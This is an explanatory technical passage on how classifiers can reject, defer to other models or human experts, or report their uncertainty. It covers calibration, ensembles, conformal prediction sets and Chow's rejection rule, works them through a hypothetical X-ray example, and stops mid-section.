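# Rejection, dynamic model selection, learning to defer and uncertainty estimation in decisions shared by people and machines

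## The four things an unsure classifier can do

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each case one label from a fixed list, such as normal or abnormal for an X-ray, or genuine or fraudulent for a card payment. An ordinary classifier labels every case, even when it does little better than guess, and in medicine or criminal justice a wrong label can do real harm. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, list four other options for a system that can identify cases where its answer is unreliable: it can give no answer (rejection), hand the case to another model (dynamic model selection), hand it to a human expert (learning to defer), or answer and tell the user how uncertain the answer is (uncertainty estimation).

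### What a classifier learns and what it reports

Training starts from cases with known labels. A loss function sets the penalty for each combination of predicted and true label; the simplest charges 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a classifier $f$ is its expected loss over all the cases it might meet,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $X$ is a case, $Y$ its true label and $\ell$ the loss. Nobody has all the cases, so training minimises the average loss on the training set instead. That average is only an estimate of the risk. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out, the classifier that minimises it will normally not be the one with the lowest true risk.

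Most classifiers compute a probability for every label before choosing one, such as 0.8 for abnormal and 0.2 for normal. The highest probability commonly serves as the confidence score. A classifier is calibrated if the answers it gives at 80% are right 80% of the time. Many classifiers are not calibrated, so their scores can't be read as the chance of being right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, confidently mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other as "stone wall" at 88%.

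Developers therefore keep back some labelled cases, called the calibration set, and study the classifier's confidence scores on them. Scores on the training cases are a poor guide because the model has already fitted those cases. If a developer wants the classifier to answer 90% of cases and leave the rest, they set the threshold at the tenth percentile of the calibration set's confidence scores. Despite the data set's name, this step only sets a threshold, and making the probabilities more accurate is a separate task.

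### A running example

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 X-rays in three groups. Each X-ray is either normal or abnormal. The expert is a radiologist who reads the same images.

| Group | Images | Classifier right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 98% (686 images) | 95% (665 images) |
| B | 200 | 80% (160 images) | 90% (180 images) |
| C | 100 | 60% (60 images) | 55% (55 images) |
| All | 1,000 | 90.6% (906 images) | 90.0% (900 images) |

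We also assume that the classifier's confidence equals its accuracy in each group, so it is 0.98 on every image in A, 0.80 in B and 0.60 in C. Real systems are far less tidy, but this keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. The radiologist is ten points better than the classifier on B and somewhat worse on A and C, so it seems to matter who reads the images in each group, even though the totals are close.

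When a classifier does not answer every case, its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is its average loss on those cases. With a threshold of 0.70, the hospital's classifier answers groups A and B, so its coverage is 90%. It makes 14 errors in A and 40 in B, or 54 errors in 900 answers, so its selective risk is 6%, compared with 9.4% if it answered everything. Somebody still has to decide the hundred images in group C.

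### Two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence of 0.60 doesn't show why the classifier is unsure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili may rate both at fifty-fifty, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, while the result of the toss can't be known until the coin lands. Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the outcome and epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge. In a classifier, epistemic uncertainty commonly arises because the developer chose a type of model that cannot represent the true pattern (model uncertainty), or because there is too little data to find the best model of that type (approximation or estimation uncertainty).

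A single probability doesn't show whether doubt comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. A coin known to be fair has a 1/2 probability of heads, and so does a coin whose bias is completely unknown, after averaging over every possible bias. The difference matters when the system can refuse, wait or ask, because the best choice among these depends on what would remove the doubt. It might not matter if the system had to answer every case, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often use this argument to defend plain probabilities.

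The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the set-up. Two classes may overlap when the classifier sees one measurement per case but separate cleanly when it sees two. An X-ray that is ambiguous from the front may be clear once a side view is available, so what looked like randomness was missing information. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data, more features or a richer class of models. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and separates epistemic uncertainty that more samples can remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. It is probably safest for system builders to name the resource, because "more images from this hospital would help" is a testable claim, whereas "this uncertainty is epistemic" may not be.

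### One form for the four actions

Ruggieri and Pugnana write rejection, model selection and deferral in nearly the same way. A rejector $g$ looks at each case $x$ and decides whether to use the classifier's answer:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1,\\ \text{something else} & \text{if } g(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

(Many papers swap the two values, so anyone comparing formulas should check which one stands for acceptance.)

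A classifier that rejects a case gives no answer. Ambiguity rejection removes cases for which two or more labels are plausible, usually those near the boundary between classes. Novelty rejection removes cases unlike the training data, on which a model may be confident but wrong. Neither specifies who will decide the case afterwards.

In dynamic model selection, a second classifier, or one of several, answers when the first does not. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of a small device that runs a low-energy model with few inputs on most cases and a high-energy model with all the inputs on the difficult ones. In learning to defer, the second decision-maker is a person. The formula barely changes, but the developer must now design around an expert who cannot be retrained, may answer inconsistently, and can take only a limited number of cases. But the expert may know things that are missing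 from $x$, such as the result of another medical test.

Uncertainty estimation fits the form only loosely, since $g$ is always 1. The classifier answers every case and attaches either a measure of certainty or a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Ruggieri and Pugnana recommend it where a missing or late answer would do damage, as in collision detection, aircraft autopilots or blocking online fraud. A set of labels helps most when there are many possible labels. For the X-rays, a radiologist given the set "normal or abnormal" learns only that the classifier cannot decide.

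| Family | Uncertainty it addresses | Who answers instead | Data it needs beyond ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection: ambiguity | Mainly aleatoric | Nobody specified | Held-out labelled cases to set a threshold, or a stated cost per rejection |
| Rejection: novelty | Epistemic, from gaps in the training data | Nobody specified | Often none: the training inputs, even without labels, can be enough to fit a detector |
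| Dynamic model selection | Epistemic, from the choice of model | Another model | Several differing models and a labelled set on which to compare them |
| Learning to defer | Either kind, weighed against the expert's own errors | A human expert | The expert's answers, with true labels, on a sample of cases |
| Uncertainty estimation | Both | Nobody; the user receives the answer with its uncertainty | Usually held-out labelled cases |

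The first row includes the word "mainly" because sources disagree about which kind of uncertainty ambiguity rejection covers. Ruggieri and Pugnana tie it to aleatoric uncertainty. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, also include cases that a model gets wrong because it is too simple, for example when it draws a straight boundary where the true one curves. They count these errors as epistemic because a richer class of models would fix them. *Position* (2025) traces such conflicts to differing definitions. Some researchers call an error irreducible if no model in the chosen class avoids it, others only if no model of any class could. Both sides would reject the same images, so the label matters little until someone has to choose a remedy.

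A single system can combine several of these actions. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss of a weaker model into an irreducible part $I$, which even a perfect predictor would suffer, and a reducible part $D$. The expected loss is $I + D$ if the system uses the weaker model, $I + \alpha$ if it calls a stronger decision-maker, where $\alpha$ is a penalty for the call, and a fixed $\beta$ if it abstains. The call is worth making only if $D$ exceeds $\alpha$ and $I + \alpha$ is below $\beta$. When most of the loss is irreducible, the call helps little because the stronger decision-maker can only remove $D$.

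The method requires several independent labels for each case in its calibration data, and it clearly helps only when the two parts of the loss do not rise and fall together. Its main set-up also assumes that the stronger decision-maker is at least as good as the weaker one on every case, which is not true of the radiologist in the running example.

### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejectors by their connection to the classifier. A separated rejector is a filter in front of the classifier. It examines each case without the classifier's output and passes on only the cases it accepts. For example, a detector fitted to recordings of adult patients could reject recordings of children. A developer can add such a filter to any existing classifier, and the classifier does not have to process the cases that the filter removes. However, the filter has no information about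 where the classifier goes wrong. Separated rejectors are therefore used mostly to detect novel cases, because detecting ambiguous ones requires label probabilities, which usually come from the classifier.

A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output to decide whether to accept it. The threshold of 0.70 on the X-rays is an example. This design can handle both ambiguity and novelty if the confidence score captures them, and it works on a finished model whose inner workings the developer cannot access. However, it depends entirely on the score, and the quality of a score is hard to evaluate. The classifier also does not benefit from the rejector during training, because it is still trained to handle cases that the rejector will later remove.

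An integrated rejector is part of the classifier itself, usually as an extra "reject" label. The X-ray model would choose among normal, abnormal and reject, and training would penalise errors and rejections together. Because prediction and rejection can adapt to each other, performance may be better than with looser designs. But the developer must know the model well enough to alter it, may need a new training algorithm, and must retrain the whole model whenever the rejector changes. A hospital that expects its staffing to vary from month to month might prefer a threshold it can change quickly.

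The designs can also be combined. *GLiDE* (2026) presents a fast decision model distilled from reasoning models. The model learns an "I don't know" option from its training targets, and the application then applies a confidence threshold to the model's output. The application can accept "I don't know" when the model selects it and still withhold any other answer that falls below the threshold. The paper calls the threshold rule "deferral", but here it counts as rejection because it does not depend on who receives the case.

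### Where the methods came from

The reject option began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Ruggieri and Pugnana also trace dynamic model selection to Chow's work.

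Learning to defer is much younger. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, a paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, objected that rejection treats the moment of passing a case on as the end of the story. Somebody still has to decide, and that person makes mistakes too. Their change to the mathematics is small. A classifier with a reject option incurs, on each case, the loss

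$$g(x)\,\ell(f(x), y) + (1 - g(x))\,a,$$

where $a$ is a fixed cost of rejection. Madras and colleagues replaced $a$ with $\ell(h(x), y)$, the loss of the expert's own answer $h(x)$. They then proved that rejection is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every case, so that a constant can stand in for it. The radiologist's error rate is 5% in group A, 10% in B and 45% in C, and no single value of $a$ can represent all three.

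*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey published in March 2026 by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, places rejection and deferral in the middle of a range of arrangements between people and machines. Human oversight is at one end, where the machine predicts and a person accepts or overrules each prediction. Uncertainty estimation belongs closest to this end, because the decision stays with the user. So does a variant in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), in which the person decides every case and the system chooses only what information to show. At the other end, person and machine learn together and correct each other over repeated rounds. In rejection and deferral, which the survey groups as "learning to abstain", an algorithm assigns each case to the machine or the person, and whoever receives it decides alone.

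They argue for this middle position because people cannot check every prediction and, when they do check, may trust the machine too much or too little. They also caution that nobody has thoroughly investigated how much rejection helps in collaboration with people, and that a case that is hard for the machine may be just as hard for the person who takes it over. Group C is an example, since the classifier would get 60 of the 100 images right and the radiologist gets 55.

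## Measuring how sure the classifier is

In the running example, we assume that the classifier's confidence equals its accuracy in each group. In practice, a developer has to compute a confidence score and check it on cases with known labels. Rejection thresholds and deferral rules both depend on that score, and the radiologist sometimes sees it on the screen.

### Computing a score

The last layer of a neural network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$. The softmax function turns these raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

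$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The highest of these probabilities is the easiest confidence score to obtain, because the network already computes it. But it is a single number, so a low value does not indicate which kind of uncertainty caused it.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct an overconfident network. The developer divides every raw score by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax, and chooses the $T$ that makes the true labels of the calibration set most probable. With raw scores of 2 for abnormal and 0 for normal, the network gives abnormal a probability of 0.88. With $T = 2$ this falls to 0.73. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change, and the method needs only a set of labelled cases. But if the network is overconfident on images from a portable scanner and underconfident on the rest, no single value of $T$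 corrects both. Temperature scaling also does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

A deep ensemble makes some separation possible. The developer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points, averages their probabilities on each new image, and measures how much they disagree. The usual measure relies on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. If $p_n$ stands for the probabilities from network $n$ and $\bar p$ for the average over all $N$ networks, then

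$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose four networks each give an X-ray a 50% chance of being abnormal. With base-2 logarithms, the total uncertainty and each network's own entropy are both 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. On a second X-ray, two networks give 90% and two give 10%. The average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits count as epistemic. More training images might make the networks agree on the second X-ray, but would probably do little to reduce the uncertainty on the first. The split is only as reliable as the ensemble, because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

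An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble using only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. If the developer leaves it on at prediction time, repeated passes over the same image give slightly different probabilities, and their spread serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction requires many passes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for retinal disease screening, used fifty passes per image.

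### Checking the score

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the classifier's answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|.$$

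Here are 100 hypothetical answers in three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.065, so confidence differs from accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and errors in opposite directions within one bin cancel out.

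A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence score is useless for identifying its errors. The hospital's classifier is right on 90.6% of all images. If it gave every image a confidence of 0.906, its ECE would be zero, but the score would not help choose which images to pass on. If its confidence were instead 0.70 in group A, 0.60 in B and 0.55 in C, the ECE would be very poor, at about 0.24. The groups would still be in the right order, however, and a threshold that rejects the least confident 10% would still pick out group C. A rejection rule based on percentiles therefore needs only a good ranking. Calibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability, for instance to compare it with the radiologist's accuracy.

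The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant confidence of 0.906 gives a score of 0.085, and the original confidences of 0.98, 0.80 and 0.60 give 0.070.

On real data, too, a classifier can have one of the two qualities without the other. Jebeli and colleagues assembled more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets, covering age-related macular degeneration (AMD), diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. The table gives the ECE for one of their networks, a general-purpose image model with a newly trained final layer. Test-time augmentation, in the last column, averages the network's probabilities over 20 randomly altered copies of each photograph.

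| Disease | Single pass | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of five | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.183 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| Glaucoma | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.164 | 0.059 |

Fifty dropout passes and an ensemble of five changed very little, perhaps more because of the set-up than the methods. The ensemble members shared the same frozen image features and differed only in the final layer, which was also where dropout applied, so their predictions could not vary much. Five networks trained separately from the start might have done better.

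The network was much better at separating diseased from healthy eyes for AMD than for diabetic retinopathy. A randomly chosen diseased photograph scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 91% of the time for AMD and 79% for diabetic retinopathy. But calibration was far worse for AMD, probably because training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which tends to push its predicted probability above its true frequency. Temperature scaling could not fully undo such a shift, because it leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

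For a model pretrained on retinal photographs, test-time augmentation improved calibration on AMD, lowering the ECE from 0.276 to 0.173, but it also reduced the chance of ranking a diseased eye above a healthy one from 88% to 81%. A loss function designed to improve calibration on everyday photographs made calibration worse on all three diseases. It seems hard to recommend any method in advance on this evidence, so a developer should probably measure calibration and ranking separately on local data before committing to fifty passes.

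### Language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the developer can read off the probability of each answer letter and treat it like any softmax probability. Confidence in a free-text answer is harder to measure. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers score lower than short ones even when both are right. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes much of this effect, but the probability of one answer can still be split between different wordings. If the model gives "heart failure" 40% and "cardiac failure" 35%, neither figure reflects the 75% it gives to that diagnosis. Some commercial models return only text, without probabilities.

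Stated confidence requires only the model's text output, because the user asks the model to write a percentage with its answer. The model generates that percentage as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often such answers are right, although training can strengthen the link. If a model writes "90%" after every answer and is right nine times in ten, the percentage is accurate on average but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The hospital classifier with its constant 0.906 has the same defect.

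A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and measure how far the answers agree. The system groups the answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share as its confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. Grouping by meaning handles differences in wording, but the method requires several answers to each question and a reliable way to group them. A model that has learned a false fact may well repeat it in all ten answers. Because the answers all come from the same trained model, their agreement cannot show what a separately trained model would have answered.

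Each approach gives one number per answer, and the checks from the previous section apply unchanged. The developer needs questions from the intended use whose answers are known. For example, good results on school examinations are weak evidence that an approach will work on medical notes, given how much the retinal results varied among three diseases of the same organ.

### From a score to a set of labels

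Conformal prediction turns a score of unknown quality into a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate. The split version needs a trained classifier and a calibration set not used in training.

The developer first defines a score for how badly a label fits a case. A common choice is $s(x, y) = 1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$, so that an improbable label has a score near 1. The next step is to compute this score for the true label of each of the $n$ calibration cases and sort the results. If the permitted error rate is $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score at position

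$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 100 calibration cases and a permitted error of 10%, $k$ is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up to 91, so the cut-off is the 91st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For an X-ray with pneumonia at 0.55, heart failure at 0.30, tuberculosis at 0.10 and normal at 0.05, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. For an X-ray with pneumonia at 0.92, it contains only pneumonia.

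The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 101 positions among all 101 scores. The set contains the true label whenever that position is 91 or lower, which has probability 91/101, or 90.1%. (The 90th score would have given 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target.) In general, the probability is at least $1 - \alpha$ and, if no two scores are equal, at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. The proof does not require the classifier to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

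However, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. Suppose the hospital calibrates on its 1,000 X-rays with a permitted error of 10%. The cut-off is the 901st smallest score. On the 906 images that the classifier gets right, the true label has a score of 0.40 or less, so the cut-off is 0.40. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.60 to enter the set, so every image gets a set with one label. These sets contain the true label for 90.6% of all images, which meets the guarantee, but for 98% of group A and only 60% of group C. If the hospital permits only 5% error, the cut-off rises to 0.80 and every image in B and C gets both labels. A developer can calibrate each group separately if the groups are known in advance and each has enough cases.

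The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a hospital has only one such set, and that the share of true labels its prediction sets capture depends on which cases the calibration set contains. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% permitted error, that share has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky hospital could easily capture 85% of true labels instead of 90%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about one point. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

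Finally, the proof requires new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts admitting sicker patients, the guarantee no longer applies to the 91st score from last year.

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models for cancer analysis, found that the set contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases that the classifier got wrong. This figure means little without the size of the sets, because a set that includes every label always contains the correct one. In one of the study's examples, the set contained three subtypes of breast cancer. Such a set may be more useful to a doctor who can order another test than to one who must choose a treatment today.

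### Showing sets to people

Straitouri and colleagues proposed requiring the expert to choose a label from the prediction set, so that the system doesn't depend on the expert's sense of when to trust it. A larger set is more likely to contain the right label but makes the choice harder, so the method searches for the error rate $\alpha$ at which the expert should be right most often. On CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with ten possible labels, people alone were right 94.7% of the time and the best classifier 96.4%. The researchers estimated that people using the system would be right 99.0% of the time, but they didn't test it with people. They simulated the expert from a table of the mistakes that people make when they see all ten labels, and assumed that removing some labels doesn't change the relative appeal of the others.

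Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) tested prediction sets with real people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collecting 194,407 answers from 2,751 participants on noisy images with 16 possible labels. When the set contained the right label and the image was not too easy, people did better with smaller sets. They also did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could answer "Other" and name a different label. People who answered "Other" sometimes found the right label when the set lacked it, but more often they rejected a set that contained it.

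Requiring people to choose from a prediction set can cause errors that average accuracy doesn't reveal. If the set omits the true label, a radiologist who would have found it alone is now certain to be wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to keep the frequency of such harm below a limit that the user chooses. In data from two studies with human participants, reducing this harm also lowered accuracy.

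Conformal sets may also be the wrong sets to show an expert. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels whose true probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert never confuses labels 2 and 3 with each other, but mistakes either for label 1 in 40% of cases, and guesses at random when label 1 is correct. The expert is right 49% of the time when choosing from all three labels, but 60% of the time when choosing from only labels 2 and 3, because the expert is then wrong only when label 1 is correct. A conformal set adds labels in order of probability, so it cannot leave out the most likely label and keep the others.

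De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set of labels is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. They propose a greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever label most improves the expert's estimated accuracy. On the noisiest images in their test, a simulated expert using this method reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 86.0% using the best conformal method and 60.3% without help. Most of the benefit came from having a set at all. The greedy method's 1.4-point advantage over the best conformal method is probably optimistic, because the greedy method was given an exact model of the simulated expert's behavior.

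The cleanest evidence that sets help people comes from a randomised trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024). The trial had 450 paid participants and three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Participants received no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set, and could choose labels that were not suggested. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right label about equally often. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label sets on all three tasks, but not consistently faster. Conformal sets presumably helped more because they were smaller on average and their size showed how sure the model was.

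On the emotion task, people given conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given three labels. But the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, and on two of the three tasks the model alone did better than people with its help. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge, so the result may not hold for radiologists. But it shows that even when sets help people, it doesn't follow that people with sets should make the decision.

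Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the link between a coverage guarantee and a decision-maker's goals is unclear. In the worked example above, a set of pneumonia and heart failure doesn't show whether heart failure has a probability of 0.45 or 0.16, which a doctor weighing the risks of a treatment would want to know.

### Showing confidence to people

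An alternative is to show the calibrated probability itself, though this works less well than one would expect. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe one user study in which people did better with skewed confidence scores than with calibrated ones, and another in which scores helped whether or not they were calibrated.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offer an explanation. A person who knows things that the classifier does not, such as the patient's history, has some confidence of their own before seeing the classifier's. A sensible person will then lean further towards "abnormal" as either confidence rises. But calibration only makes the classifier's figure right on average over everything the person might know. Take 400 hypothetical patients:

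| | Classifier gives 40% | Classifier gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist less suspicious | 10 of 100 abnormal | 75 of 100 abnormal |
| Radiologist more suspicious | 70 of 100 abnormal | 45 of 100 abnormal |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients in the left column are abnormal and 120 of the 200 in the right. The best policy is to answer "abnormal" for the groups with 70 and 75 abnormal patients and "normal" for the other two, which is right for 290 patients. But this means answering "normal" when the radiologist and the classifier are both most confident that the patient is abnormal, which no sensible radiologist would do. The best policy that never switches from "abnormal" to "normal" as either one's confidence in "abnormal" rises is right for 280.

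Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the classifier's confidence aligned with the person's if the true chance of the outcome never falls when both confidences stay the same or rise. They prove that alignment lets a sensible person decide optimally, and that a developer can achieve it by calibrating the classifier separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the screen would show 10%, 75%, 70% or 45%, and the radiologist could answer "abnormal" whenever the figure is above 50%. In practice, though, the radiologist has to give an opinion before seeing the classifier's confidence.

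Their first evidence was only suggestive, because it came from existing data on four tasks that differed in many ways besides alignment. Advice from a classifier improved people's judgements on all four, but people with advice outperformed the classifier alone only on the task with the best alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, therefore ran an experiment in which 703 participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile they could partly see. The advice was equally well calibrated in three groups, but the researchers biased the visible cards to make alignment better or worse. Participants whose initial guess was poor switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the groups with better alignment.

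In that comparison, both the cards and the machine's displayed confidence differed between groups. A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, and the only difference was that the displayed confidence had been recalibrated against people's own confidence. This is closer to what a hospital could do, and the gain was about two percentage points. The researchers suspect that finer recalibration or more data would increase it.

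Alignment might also make it easier to learn from experience when to trust the machine. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure learning by regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy over $T$ decisions. If the person's confidence has $H$ levels and the machine's has $B$, then in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{HBT}$, because the person must learn separately what to do at each combination of levels. Under perfect alignment, the person needs to learn only one cut-off on the machine's confidence for each level of their own, and regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, however many levels the machine's confidence has.

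On data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, learning rules that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that did not, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was predicting incomes from census data, where higher machine confidence often did not mean a higher chance of the outcome. The learners in these tests were algorithms that saw the true answer after every decision, whereas a radiologist who calls an X-ray normal and sends the patient home may never find out whether that was correct.

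## Rejecting ambiguous cases

A system can also use the confidence score itself to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. This suits ambiguous cases, because even their most likely answer has a low probability. The developer has to choose the probability below which the system rejects a case. When the losses from errors and rejections are known, the rule Chow described in 1970 gives this threshold.

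### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. If the classifier gives case $x$ its most probable label, it is wrong with probability $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, which is also the expected cost of answering. Any other label would cost more on average. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the true label is, so the cheapest policy is to

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } \max_k p_k(x) < 1 - c.$$

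If the hospital sets $c$ at 0.25, the threshold is 0.75 and the system rejects group C, where the confidence is 0.60.

| Rejected groups | Coverage | Accuracy on answered images | Errors | Cost of rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.6% | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| C | 90% | 94.0% | 54 | 25 | 79 |
| B and C | 70% | 98.0% | 14 | 75 | 89 |

Rejecting group B as well would prevent 40 errors but add 50 to the cost of rejections. It would lower the total cost only if $c$ were below 0.20. $c$ must also account for what happens to the rejected images. If the radiologist reads group C, each rejection costs at least 0.45, more than the 0.40 that the classifier's own answer would cost.

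Rejection is never worthwhile if its cost $c$ exceeds $(K-1)/K$, because the highest of $K$ probabilities is at least $1/K$ and the chance of error is therefore at most $(K-1)/K$. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) give this limit in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*. It is 0.5 for two labels and 0.9 for ten. Hendrickx and colleagues instead give $1/K$, which is correct for two labels but too low for more. With ten labels, it would rule out any cost above 0.1, yet if the most probable label has a probability of only 0.3, answering has an expected cost of 0.7, so rejecting at a cost of 0.5 is better.

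Hendrickx and colleagues also advise keeping $c$ below the error rate of a model that always chooses the most frequent label. If 95% of X-rays are normal, this limit is 0.05. When $c$ is above the limit, rejecting every X-ray leads to a higher average loss than calling every X-ray normal, but rejecting some of them can still reduce the loss. For example, if $c$ is 0.25, rejecting an X-ray with a 50% chance of being abnormal is better than labelling it, however rare abnormal X-rays are.

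Chow's rule does not need accurate probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if $c$ is 0.2, a label with probability 0.88 leads to the same decision as one with probability 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Ramaswamy and colleagues use a similar shortcut. When $c$ is at most 0.5, no more than one label can have a probability above $1-c$, so the system only has to find out whether any label does. One of their methods learns roughly $\log_2 K$ functions instead of $K$, which means ten functions for 1,024 labels.

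If some errors are worse than others, the system compares $c$ with the lowest expected loss of any answer. For example, missing an abnormal X-ray might have a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.2. If an X-ray has a 30% chance of being abnormal, the expected loss is 0.30 for answering "normal" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for answering "abnormal". With $c$ at 0.25, the system should answer "abnormal", although "normal" is more probable. If both errors had a loss of 1, it would reject the same X-ray, because the lowest expected loss would be 0.30.

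### Three ways to state the goal

Few hospitals could say what a rejection costs in units of wrong diagnoses. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare the fixed-cost formulation with two that avoid the question. Both rely on coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$. With $g(x) = 1$ for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one,

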